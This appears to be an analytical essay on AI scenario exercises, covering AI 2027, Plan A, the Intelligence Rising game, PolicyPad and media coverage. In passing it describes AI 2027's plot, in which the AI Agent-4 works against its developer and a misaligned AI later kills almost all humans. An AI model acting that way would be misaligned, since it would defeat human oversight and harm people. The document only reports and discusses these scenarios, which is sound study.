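In Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026, some people ask chatbots whether they have feelings. The early answers are erratic and embarrass the companies, which start training their chatbots to say something more acceptable. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he only thought to ask how chatbots would see themselves once he had reached that part of the story. Someone who writes year by year has to say what people do with the machines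 they acquired the year before, and may run into questions that a forecaster working through a prepared list would miss.

The plot of *AI 2027* needed an AI with goals of its own, and Lifland and his co-writers realised they didn't know what those goals would be. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote out several hypotheses, which became a separate forecast published alongside the story, and gave the fictional AI the goals they thought most likely.

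They also learned from trying and failing to write a good ending that depended less on luck. In the published slowdown ending, the leading company makes its AI safe within a few months. A version in which this takes much longer needed assumptions about international politics that they found hard to believe, presumably because a country that stops developing AI for years has to trust its rivals to stop too.

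Lifland thought this was worth knowing, but it mainly shows that the writers could not think of a believable route at the time. Such a route may still exist. Four of the five later helped write *Plan A*, whose plot is a long delay of this kind. The two works don't contradict each other, because *Plan A* recommends the delay rather than predicting it.

According to Kokotajlo, writing out a future in detail can change the writer's opinion of it in either direction. Sometimes the plot has a hole that the writer can't fix, and sometimes a future that had sounded crazy turns out to consist of sensible steps. Finding a hole is more trustworthy, because the writer can ask colleagues to fill it. A growing sense that the story is plausible may only be the effect Carroll found among students who imagined an election result.

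Writers can also miss a gap completely. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI assistants were playing video games with their users by 2026. He later told Collier that he should have done some rough arithmetic, because processing the images is very expensive and the feature would bring in little money. The scene made sense without a budget, so writing it did not lead him to work one out.

All of this evidence comes from people describing their own work, in Kokotajlo's case nearly five years later. Listing open questions might work just as well as writing a scenario. A fair test would give one group of analysts a week to write a scenario and another a week to list open questions, then have outsiders judge which group had found more that mattered.

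### A session of Intelligence Rising

Players learn differently because other people keep interfering with their plans. The best-documented role-play about advanced AI is Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin began developing at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the game is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions about AI, and it now has five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game.

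Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe an early version for eight players. It works like this:

1. Each player takes a role. Two players lead the American government, as president and secretary of defense, and two lead the Chinese government in the equivalent posts. The other four are the chief executives and the heads of the AI labs at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Chinese company Tencent. Sheets of background information describe each organisation and character.
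2. At the start of a turn the players negotiate. They can offer one another money, data or support, and they can make threats.
3. They then decide on their actions, some public and some private. Each organisation has a limited number of units of AI "talent", which it can spend on research or on turning existing technology into products, either openly or in secret.
4. Research follows a technology tree, a chart in which players have to develop the earlier technologies before they can start on later ones.
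5. The players roll one die for each unit of talent to find out whether a project succeeds. A running measure called "world chaos" records the instability that AI causes along the way.

Suppose, in an invented turn, that a player heads Alphabet's lab and has four units of talent to assign. Her chief executive wants a product that will earn money this year, the president offers her lighter regulation if she works on cyber defence, and she suspects that Tencent is secretly developing something more advanced. The player may be a civil servant who has always argued that AI companies should publish their research. After ten minutes in the role, she has hidden a project from her own government and can explain why it seemed reasonable. If she had only read about these pressures in a report, she would probably have judged the company from outside.

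In an earlier, freer form of the game, players chose their own roles and could try almost anything. Games usually lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The designers asked players to be realistic without being too cautious, and suggested that one action in ten be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of being taken. This rule of thumb is a simple way to give a story a typical number of surprises, which Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably lacked.

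A debrief follows immediately. The facilitator, who runs the game, reveals anything still secret. The players assess how well their characters did by the characters' own standards, discuss what surprised them, and record any disagreement with how the facilitator decided the results of their actions.

Those disagreements matter because the facilitator decides much of what happens in a game. In one free-form game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1%, but most people were content because they received a universal basic income. Newspaper sources confirmed that someone had built artificial general intelligence, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was about to found a small city on Mars. The players' decisions influenced these events, but the facilitator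 determined the effects of those decisions and the pace of technical progress. A figure like 17.1% therefore depends heavily on one person's view of the economy. The later version's fixed technology tree leaves the facilitator less discretion, but it builds in the designers' views about which inventions lead to which.

### What the designers learned from repeated games

By 2019, Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. They found few patterns in the free-form games because each game unfolded differently. They could compare more across games of the more structured version, though they had played it only a few times.

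In almost all of those games, the players kept putting every resource they could spare into more advanced technology, even when they couldn't say what it would be good for and earlier advances had already caused trouble. As the number of available projects grew, many players felt overwhelmed. Some chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and others fixed on a distant goal. The designers suspected that the rules partly caused this but thought it might also happen in reality if AI speeds up AI research.

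They also concluded that all the players often needed to cooperate on safety for any of them to reach a good outcome. Players reached agreements more easily when they started early or recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion. Such a threat could even lead players to overlook earlier spying and sabotage.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. In the games, AI development depended critically on cybersecurity, and unexpected crises could change its course dramatically.

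Forty-three games are enough to show what players of this game tend to do, but not how governments behave. The players all worked with a technology tree that contains destabilising inventions and a score that rises with instability, so the designers had already made unrestrained competition harmful. Players also know that the game will be over by evening, so a president who races ahead in the last turn doesn't have to govern afterwards. And developing a new technology is more fun than leaving it alone. The persistent racing may reflect real incentives, but finding out how much of it comes from these rules would take games with different ones.

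Players could also mistake the assumed speed of progress, which is a rule of the game, for a finding. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they compress dramatic technical change into a period whose politics players can still imagine, partly to make the game more exciting. They say so in every debrief, because players could otherwise leave believing the game was evidence that transformative AI is near.

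The evidence that players learn anything is weak. In 2019 the designers reported that participants seemed highly satisfied, and that most wanted to play again and many wanted to read more about the issues. These answers show that players were interested, but not that they understood the Chinese government, for example, any better than before. There was also no control group, so we can't compare the players with similar people who spent the same time at a good lecture.

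Researchers could easily design a better test of perspective-taking. They could randomly assign officials to the game or to a written briefing, and a month later ask each official to explain the position of one of the other parties. People who hold that position would then rate the explanations without knowing who had played. If they rated the players' explanations no higher than the others, the players would have learned less about other perspectives from the game than it seemed.

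### Whether acting a part helps to predict the other side

Older evidence suggests that role-play can help people predict decisions, though this evidence does not cover decisions about AI. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong on real conflicts. Both experts and novices predicted the outcome badly when the researchers only told them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When people played the opponents and interacted with one another, their decisions matched the real ones much more often.

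Scenario exercises are said to help because nobody can work out alone how several people with conflicting aims will respond to one another. An official at the benefits agency may guess correctly that a claimants' charity will oppose in-person medical examinations. She is less likely to foresee that the charity will offer to accept examinations for new claims if the agency exempts existing claimants, and that the doctors' union will then refuse to carry out any examinations. When colleagues play the charity and the union, both the offer and the refusal can come up within an hour.

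Avin and colleagues combine two earlier authors' suggestions about when role-play is worthwhile. It suits situations in which the outcome depends on how several parties respond to one another, their options are unclear, and large organisations may have to cooperate. It also works best when people expect big changes and the parties are in conflict. The quarrel over medical examinations fits these conditions. An official who wants to know how many minutes a program saves per claim would do better to time it than to use role-play.

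The success with past conflicts carries over to AI only in part. Those researchers could compare each role-play with what the real parties had decided, but nobody can yet check a game set in 2035. The parties to an existing dispute also have known aims, whereas a player representing Alphabet ten years from now has to guess the company's aims and may not know much about its current ones. The designers of Intelligence Rising noticed that most players had some idea of what an American president can do but knew much less about what the head of an AI lab does. Players who fill that gap with a caricature will learn to expect real lab heads to behave like it.

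Scenario exercises can also teach participants about their own bias. In experiments that Avin and colleagues cite, people who received the same briefing interpreted it differently depending on their assigned role, and people with the same data made different forecasts. An agency could give all its officials the same report on its drafting program and have half play managers and half play claimants. Suppose the program makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases. The managers may call this a good result, while the claimants work out that it affects 2,000 people a year. When the officials compare notes, they can see how a role they took on within the last hour changed the way they interpreted the same figure.

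### Cases that bring out disagreement

People can also learn about one another from an illustrative use case without acting anything out. A parent, a teacher and a pupil would probably all agree that an AI tutor should respect children's privacy. But they may disagree about what the tutor should do if a fourteen-year-old girl tells it that her classmates are bullying her and asks it not to tell anyone.

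The parent wants the tutoring program to inform the family. The teacher wants it to inform the school, which has a duty to act. The pupil says that nobody her age would ever confide in it again if it did either. When asked the general question, they had agreed on the word "privacy", so nobody noticed that they disagreed about who should be able to read what.

Changing one detail at a time shows what the participants' opinions depend on. If the girl is eight, the pupil may agree that an adult should know. If her father is hurting her, the parent can no longer defend a rule that the program should always tell the family. The parent may then settle for telling "a responsible adult", and the group has to decide who that is. They have made progress on a rule for the tutor without estimating how often children tell a tutoring program such things.

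The case would serve this purpose even if it never happened, so its lack of predictive value is no objection. But whoever selects the case has a great deal of influence over the discussion. A group that starts with the bullied girl will talk about protection, while one that starts with a boy whose parents read all his messages and punish him for criticising them will talk about freedom from surveillance. To counter this, organisers can use both cases or let participants bring their own.

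### Therapists, lawyers and a chatbot's rules

Language models follow written policies on how to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Developers mostly write these policies themselves, although people use the models for legal and psychological problems on which developers have no special knowledge. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when specialists help write the policies using realistic cases.

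The researchers began by observing nine American mental health specialists in 19 online workshops with OpenAI between January and April 2024. The specialists sorted examples of messages that a distressed user might send and argued about the categories. Later they drafted rules for the model's answers, voted on them and merged those that overlapped. As they did this, they looked for quick ways to see how a model would behave under a rule they had just proposed.

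PolicyPad is software that lets a small group write a policy for an AI model in a shared document. Each member has a private panel for testing the model under the current draft and can copy revealing answers into the document for the others to discuss. Feng and colleagues took their starting cases from existing collections of realistic situations in mental health care and legal practice.

Suppose a user writes at two in the morning that she has stopped taking her medication and feels wonderful. The group's draft has a rule that the model should recommend professional help, and the model politely does so. A psychologist notices that the model never asked what the medication was or whether the user was alone. The psychologist adds a rule that the model should find this out first, then tries again. The model now asks six questions in a row, which might drive a distressed person away. Before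 seeing either answer, the psychologist might have said that the original rule covered everything.

Feng and colleagues evaluated the PolicyPad software with 22 specialists, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, who worked in eight groups. The policies that groups wrote with PolicyPad differed more from the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic than policies written under a baseline condition did. The new material included more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert and rules about obtaining essential information early in a conversation.

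This is stronger evidence than a report that participants enjoyed themselves, because outsiders can read and compare the policies. But it is evidence only that the rules are new, and they may have been left out of earlier policies for good reason. Showing that the rules are better would require finding out whether they help the people who use the model.

Unlike most scenarios about transformative AI, these cases involve a model that already exists, so specialists can check within a minute whether it behaves as they expect. They had to imagine only the user's reaction, and for that they relied on their professional experience. Feng and colleagues had recruited people with advanced degrees and at least two years of practical work with clients. Clients might have had different ideas about when they want a chatbot to send them to a professional.

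### What computing researchers use scenarios for

*PolicyPad* belongs to a fast-growing literature. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025. They found 555 records and kept the 59 full papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later. Across all technologies, the number of scenario papers rose from an average of two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024.

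Barnett and colleagues found that researchers used scenarios for five main purposes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Purpose | What it could mean for AI tutors |
|---|---|
| Learn what the people concerned need and value | Teachers describe a school day and say where a tutor would help or get in the way |
| Enable marginalised groups to imagine technological futures | Deaf pupils write a story about a tutor designed for them |
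| Provoke ethical reflection and critical awareness | Student programmers discuss a tutor that reports lazy pupils to their parents |
| Anticipate threats and risks | Security staff work out how a thief could obtain pupils' conversations |
| Explore how people see a technology, and its effects, before its launch | Parents watch a film about a tutor that is not yet on sale |

None of these purposes requires a claim that the scenario is likely. The security staff come closest to needing one, because they want to know what could really happen, so the usual questions about probability should apply to their work. The deaf pupils' story is useful if designers learn something from it about what those pupils want.

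The review covers only English-language papers from one library, found by searching for a list of terms such as "speculative design" and "scenario writing". It therefore describes computing research and may miss much of what sociologists or government planners do. Barnett and colleagues also left out studies that used scenarios only to improve a particular product's features.

Researchers often recommend scenarios for involving people who are not experts, since a story is easier to discuss than a technical specification. Barnett and colleagues use a scale of involvement on which researchers may consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the project. A company that asks parents to comment on a finished story about its tutor is, roughly, consulting them, while parents who decide what the story should be about and what happens to the conclusions own the project. A company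 could truthfully call either project participatory, so a reader should check who could change the story.

Intelligence Rising's designers consider its focus on powerful actors a shortcoming, because nobody plays a person with little influence. A player can learn in an afternoon how tempting secrecy can be for a president, but a worker who loses her job to the secret project appears only in the unemployment rate. The designers think they could adapt the game to include such perspectives.

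Wider participation also creates difficulties. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to study the future of AI, notes that specialists are reluctant to commit the time and that preparing people who know little about the subject takes a lot of work. Gaps in the group's knowledge can slow or derail the conversation in a role-play, so an organiser who wants both a wide range of people and a well-informed discussion has to do that preparation.

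Simulating the participants with language models, as Fröhling and colleagues did, is cheaper. The simulation produced a longer list of risks than the experts did, which can be useful to someone looking for risks. But simulation can't replace laypeople when the aim is to find out what they value, because simulated participants have no stake in the outcome, as a mother with a child at the school would.

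### Reactions today and reactions later

Researchers studying public views of a future technology can ask people who have hardly considered it or people who have just spent a day on it. Avin describes a study of views on machine learning for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, in which the polling company Ipsos MORI compared an opinion poll with the views of focus groups that had talked to experts at length and discussed the survey questions in a structured way.

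A poll can represent the whole population, but many respondents may be inventing an opinion on the spot. Members of a focus group understand the subject better after a day with experts, but they then no longer resemble the public. What they learn also depends on which experts and examples the organisers choose. If their answers differ from the poll's, this may show how opinion would change if people knew more, or it may show the influence of those experts.

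In both cases, the researchers measure how people react now to a future described to them. People may react differently when that future arrives. One reason is technomoral change, in which a technology alters the standards people use to judge it. Another is that people answering a hypothetical question don't have to act on their answer. A pupil who says she would never confide in a tutor may do so when she is upset at night and nobody else is awake, and a father who says he would pay for privacy may change his mind when he sees the price.

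The description also leaves things out. Parents who read about a tutor that keeps records will think about records because the story mentions them. Once they own the tutor, they may care more about how it speaks to their children or how often it breaks down. Barnett and colleagues quote the foresight scholar Cynthia Selin's remark that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when their authors try to be objective.

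Present reactions are still useful for present decisions. A school board that plans to introduce an AI tutor next month needs to know whether parents will object, and it would be wrong to ignore their objections on the grounds that parents will get used to the tutor. But it would be a mistake to report, after a workshop in 2026, that "parents will oppose AI tutors in 2035." The workshop established only that these parents, after hearing this story, opposed the tutor it described.

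### Whether anything reaches a decision

Exercises could have more effect if the players are the people who will make the real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior government officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each one, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet facing a simulated emergency involving AI. Officials who have already debated whom to call may respond faster in a real emergency.

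Demand for such exercises seems to be growing. In June 2026, Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs Intelligence Rising, presented a new game, Science 2030, with Google DeepMind and a British government research agency. The announcement, SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), promotes serious games as a "vital new frontier for AI governance" and calls traditional foresight tools too slow. The participation of a leading AI company shows that the games reach influential people, but not that they have changed any of those people's decisions.

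Practitioners have long complained that scenarios seldom get that far, as Wack found with his 1972 presentation at Shell. Disbelief may be part of the problem. Avin and colleagues cite RAND analyst DeWeerd's observation that readers tend to reject predictions that differ from their own, although they accept equally strange events once they have happened. Role-play may weaken this resistance because players help bring about the strange event themselves, but a minister who wasn't in the room will only read about it in a report.

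Practical obstacles can also stop an organisation from acting on what its staff learn, however good the scenario is. Imagine that the benefits agency holds an excellent exercise in May, in which officials playing claimants overwhelm it with appeals. Everyone agrees that a ten-year contract for the drafting program would be dangerous. But the agency fixed its budget in March, the supplier gives a discount only on long contracts, and the head of purchasing did not attend. In June the agency signs for ten years. What the officials learned does not change the agency's decisions, at least until one of them is in charge of the next contract.

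The agency could have held the exercise in February, invited the head of purchasing, and written down beforehand what result would make it prefer a shorter contract. The last step matters most, because without it the people in charge can present whatever they already planned to do as the lesson of the exercise.

The agency could also test whether the exercise changed decisions. Suppose it has 40 regional offices that sign their own contracts. It picks 20 at random to take part, gives the other 20 a written briefing with the same information, and looks at their contracts a year later. If 15 of the offices that took part have asked for the right to cancel early, compared with 6 of those that read the briefing, the exercise probably affected their decisions. If the figures are 15 and 14, the information was useful, but the briefing alone would have worked about as well. Feedback forms might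 not show this difference, because participants could rate the exercise equally highly in both cases.

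## What published AI scenarios did to public debate

Unlike participants in an exercise, readers of a published scenario usually can't ask the people who wrote it what they meant, and many people know the story only from a headline or a video. *AI 2027* is a good case for studying how people respond in these conditions, because its authors said beforehand what they wanted from readers and have since described the response they got.

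### What the authors asked for

Lifland told AXRP that many people had said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked out how in a way his team found plausible. A concrete story would give critics something specific to dispute and reach people who would never finish an abstract argument. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he partly wanted to "wake up the world". The heads of AI companies were talking about building superintelligence within a few years. He thought outsiders could easily dismiss this as marketing, although many researchers at the companies believed it.

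These aims can conflict, because a story that frightens people into paying attention may not make them better critics. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to encourage criticism by describing the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and inviting readers to "debate and counter" it. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The team also looked for people willing to bet against its forecasts.

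### What readers did

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that, within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Video adaptations later drew millions of views. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the size of the reaction was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

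The team soon confirmed two bets. In one, Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if, by April 2028, *AI 2027* has proved as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 story, and will receive $100 if it hasn't. He should expect to profit only if he thinks the chance of having to pay is below one in nine. Most of the other offers depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028. The team asked for bets on other questions, such as what would follow if it did.

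In one detailed criticism, Steve Newman noted that the team expected AI to do about a century of human-speed research in roughly a year. He objected that every part of the research would have to speed up by a similar amount. If 5% of the work could not go any faster, for example, the century of research would still take at least five years. The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *Plan A*. He argued that if an AI were better than the best researchers at everything, people would not slow it down on any task. Computing power for experiments could still limit progress, so the important question is how much more a better researcher could learn from the same computers.

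Wei Dai criticised the plot of the slowdown ending, in which the company catches its AI, Agent-4, working against it and locks the memory that the AI's copies share. Dai asked why such a capable AI would let this happen. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it himself. He had kept the scene because Agent-4 might be excellent at research but poor at office politics, or the company might act before Agent-4 found out.

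One reader, Yitzi, wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay rapid AI progress into the next decade. The team agreed this could happen and said such shocks were one reason its median forecast was later than the year it considered most likely.

The team had hoped for more responses like Yitzi's. Lifland told AXRP that a few people had submitted alternatives, but he found them less exciting than he had hoped and was disappointed that so much attention had produced so little good work. The $2,500 prize may have been too small for the work involved, since Lifland's team spent more than a year on its own scenario. Özcan and colleagues published their five futures three months after *AI 2027*, but as a separate project with its own method.

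Lifland also said that readers focused on the date more than the team had expected, partly because of the title. The team had considered calling the scenario "What Superintelligence Looks Like", though the web address proposed for that version also contained 2027. He saw some benefit in the attention to timing, because many readers came to believe, correctly in his view, that advanced AI could arrive quickly. Others focused on 2027 itself or were annoyed to learn that it was not the team's median estimate.

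### How a most likely year became a deadline

When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors called it "one of many possible futures". In November, Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the story. He added that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it was published, and that his own estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The team released a new forecasting model in December.

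*The Guardian* then published an article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* carries the same story and begins by saying that the expert "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The article was more careful further down, and a Romanian summary, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, includes its explanation that 2027 had been the most likely date and that other members of the team expected later ones, along with Kokotajlo's remark that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start.

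Headlines in other countries left all this out. In the full headline of tportal's Croatian article *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, Kokotajlo warned of the end of the world by 2027, then changed his mind and moved the deadline. Qubit's Hungarian headline, *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), translates as "AI is not developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed". According to the article, Kokotajlo had prophesied that AI would peak in 2027 and wipe out humanity a few years later.

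In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Antena 3 and TechCentral.ie instead say this happens by the mid-2030s. The headlines also emphasised an outcome that the authors considered very uncertain. Lifland told AXRP that he gives a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) less than a 50% chance of killing all humans, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Qubit joked that the new estimates no longer set a date for extinction. But the new model forecasts what AI will be able to do, so the missing date doesn't mean the team withdrew its warning.

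Several articles compared the old forecast's most likely year with a later date from the new model, which made the revision look larger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the figures needed for a fair comparison. The changes below use the middle of the year for any forecast that names only a year, as the project does.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent change |
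|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for human-level AI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Dates in the press | 2027, the most likely year for AI to program by itself | 2034, for superintelligence | 7 years |

The 2034 date probably wasn't Kokotajlo's either. By default, the model's website showed a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions. Several newspapers attributed that forecast to Kokotajlo, though it was labelled as Lifland's in a note beside it.

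The articles correctly reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but they treated a revised median estimate as the withdrawal of a confident prediction, which he had never made. His median had earlier moved much further in the other direction, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022.

The team accepted part of the blame, admitting that it had not reported its medians prominently. It added an explanation to the scenario's introduction and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast. These changes will help people who visit the site, but a Croatian reader who sees only tportal's headline will still think that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world by 2027 and took it back.

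### A warning that some read as advice

Some critics say that *AI 2027* encourages the race it describes. Competition with China drives much of the plot. China doesn't build an AI that shares human goals in either ending, but the United States does in the slowdown ending. A reader could therefore conclude that the world will be safe only if America wins, whatever the authors intended.

Kokotajlo replies that he was describing what AI companies plan to do. He told 80,000 Hours that people at these companies talk of building superintelligence before China and then beating China, and that "unfortunately" the world is heading towards this. The race ending, in which everyone dies, is also hard to read as a recommendation to race. But readers can accept only part of a story. A minister could believe that Chinese spies will steal an American AI without believing that the American AI will turn on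 its makers.

JD Vance, the American vice president, has read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and both sides cite him. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on if America paused. Critics think his answer shows that the scenario led him to fear China more than AI. Its defenders reply that American officials had worried about Chinese technology for years, and that it was progress for a vice president even to consider a pause. The interview can't show which side is right, because nobody knows what Vance would have said before he read the scenario.

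### Fiction with research attached

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction and dismissed some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense, according to Antena 3. He knew the text well, since the team lists him as a reviewer of drafts.

All scenarios contain invented events, so calling one fiction doesn't refute it. Marcus's criticism is more serious if readers can't tell which parts rest on research. *AI 2027* comes with long forecasts on computing power, the arrival of advanced AI and other subjects. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the figures for computing power first and based the story on them. The team later completed its forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would improve. These influenced the spacing of some events but mostly explained what the team already believed. A reader who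 sees the forecasts published alongside the story might wrongly assume that all of them came first. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The story is also much more detailed in some places than in others. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI acquires bad goals and only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but doubts that it could move enough material to build a machine civilisation so quickly, or prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. He argues that the physical world, where transport takes time and plans go wrong, is unlike chess, where we can be sure that a much stronger player will win even if we don't know how.

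Lifland's account partly supports this criticism. When Filan asked why the AI waits more than two years after becoming superintelligent before it kills anyone, Lifland said that it waits until there are enough robots and factories for it to survive without people, but that the team had not thought much about the exact timing. The team chose a biological weapon to give the story a specific ending, but believed that people would have lost anyway once such an AI controlled the economy and the armed forces. The story's claims about automated research, which the team examined closely, therefore deserve more weight than its account of the killing.

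### Whether stories of doom crowd out present harms

Other critics object to the subject itself. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Ball writes in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the idea that AI could destroy humanity.

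Kokotajlo doesn't fit Ball's argument well. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this put millions of dollars' worth of his shares at risk. His refusal is hard to explain if he was promoting OpenAI, though it doesn't make his forecasts right. His writing could still benefit the industry, since a company that seems close to building an all-powerful machine may attract investors.

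Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), at the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, make the most developed academic version of the complaint. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to human existence and found that almost none discussed the money, chips, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. They accept that speculation can stimulate the imagination, but argue that it should start from real constraints. They also argue that the public and politicians have limited attention, so focusing on one danger leaves less attention for others.

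Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024, six months before *AI 2027* came out, so their findings do not describe it. *AI 2027* improves on those papers in one respect by making chips, data centres, espionage and government decisions central to its plot. Critics such as Azeem Azhar, who expected tariffs to raise the cost of data centres, thought it underestimated these constraints, but they could at least dispute its figures.

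The review also does not measure whether writing about extinction reduces attention to present harms. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in one year, 60 of them about present harms such as biased hiring programs. The next year it publishes 200, of which 80 are about present harms. Their share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but the newspaper has published 20 more articles about them. Determining whether extinction stories reduced attention to present harms or increased it by getting editors interested in AI would require knowing what the newspaper would have published without those stories.

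Laws are just as hard to interpret. Bareis and colleagues mention a Californian bill whose supporters justified it by the danger of catastrophe. It would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it. Showing that the bill crowded out work on present harms would require evidence that legislators dropped or delayed another measure because of it. Safety tests and liability might also have helped with some present harms.

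The fact that attention is limited doesn't show which subject deserves it, and the same objection applies to Nordmann's complaint about speculation. There is also little evidence so far that *AI 2027* in particular drew attention away from present harms.

### When a published scenario changes what happens

People who read about a possible future may act on it and so change what happens, an effect called reflexivity. A report that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. A report that a bridge is unsafe can lead the city to repair it, which prevents a collapse.

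The story about the school district could have the second effect. Suppose a teachers' magazine publishes it in 2026. The company that runs the AI tutor reads it and decides to let parents see their children's conversations, and the district keeps its contract. In 2030, the story will turn out to have been wrong about the cancellation. But if the company would otherwise have kept the records secret, the story may have been right about what would have happened without it. Similarly, if the United States and China slowed down partly because of *AI 2027*, the absence of a race would not show that its authors had been wrong to expect one.

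The same reasoning lets forecasters excuse a failed warning by claiming that it prevented the disaster. The claim is believable only if there is evidence that someone acted because of the warning, and if that action could have changed the outcome. If the tutor company's minutes mention the magazine, the writer has a case, but if the district kept the contract because no other supplier existed, the writer was wrong. When Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that progress seemed slower than in the scenario, he did not suggest that the scenario had slowed it.

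A published scenario can also help cause what it describes. An official who reads that China will steal American AI might support a faster American programme, and China might respond with a faster one of its own. The race would then resemble the scenario more closely, but this would be weaker evidence of the authors' foresight because it would partly reflect the scenario's influence.

Some people worry that AI systems might imitate such stories. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so a model might learn from stories about murderous superintelligences that superintelligences behave that way. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project says it has theoretical reasons for not being too concerned.

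### A scenario labelled as a recommendation

When the team published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, it called the scenario a recommendation from the start, which made it harder to misreport. The team gave the text first to Axios, which described it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios listed the main measures as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. The headline called the scenario a "warning", but the article did not treat 2040 as a predicted date.

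"AI 2040" calls for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, because its authors think it would otherwise come much sooner. The title could still cause some of the old confusion, because someone who sees only the title might think the team now expects superintelligence in 2040, thirteen years later than in its previous scenario.

*Plan A* is a normative scenario, so critics can object that China would cheat or that the delay would cost too much. Lennard's complaint, published two months after *Plan A*, applies to both it and its predecessor, *AI 2027*, because she objects to the attention that apocalypse receives. Kaveh wrote after *Plan A* had appeared but still chose to criticize *AI 2027*, which he called a foundational text on the danger of AI. Filan was more enthusiastic, calling *AI 2040* the team's "newest coolest thing" when he introduced his interview with Lifland.

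### What the attention achieved

Visits, video views and headlines show that *AI 2027* reached people, but they don't show what people learned from it. The clearest evidence of learning is that its authors corrected parts of their forecasting model after critics found mistakes. Lifland thinks that people who became interested in AI safety through the scenario probably understand the danger more clearly than those who became interested in other ways. He presented this as an impression, and he may mostly hear from readers who liked the scenario.

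A scenario's fame on the internet may also have little effect on what the wider public considers important. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 1% of Americans named climate change as the country's most important problem, although many more worry about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that only 4% would name AI in 2027, even in a world where AI had become skilled at hacking.

Evidence of an effect on policy is weaker still. Vance read the scenario, and congressional staff have taken part in the team's tabletop exercises, but neither shows that the government decided anything differently. Better evidence would be two official memos from before and after an adviser read the scenario, with the second recommending a different policy and citing the scenario as the reason.

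## How AI scenarios have compared with events

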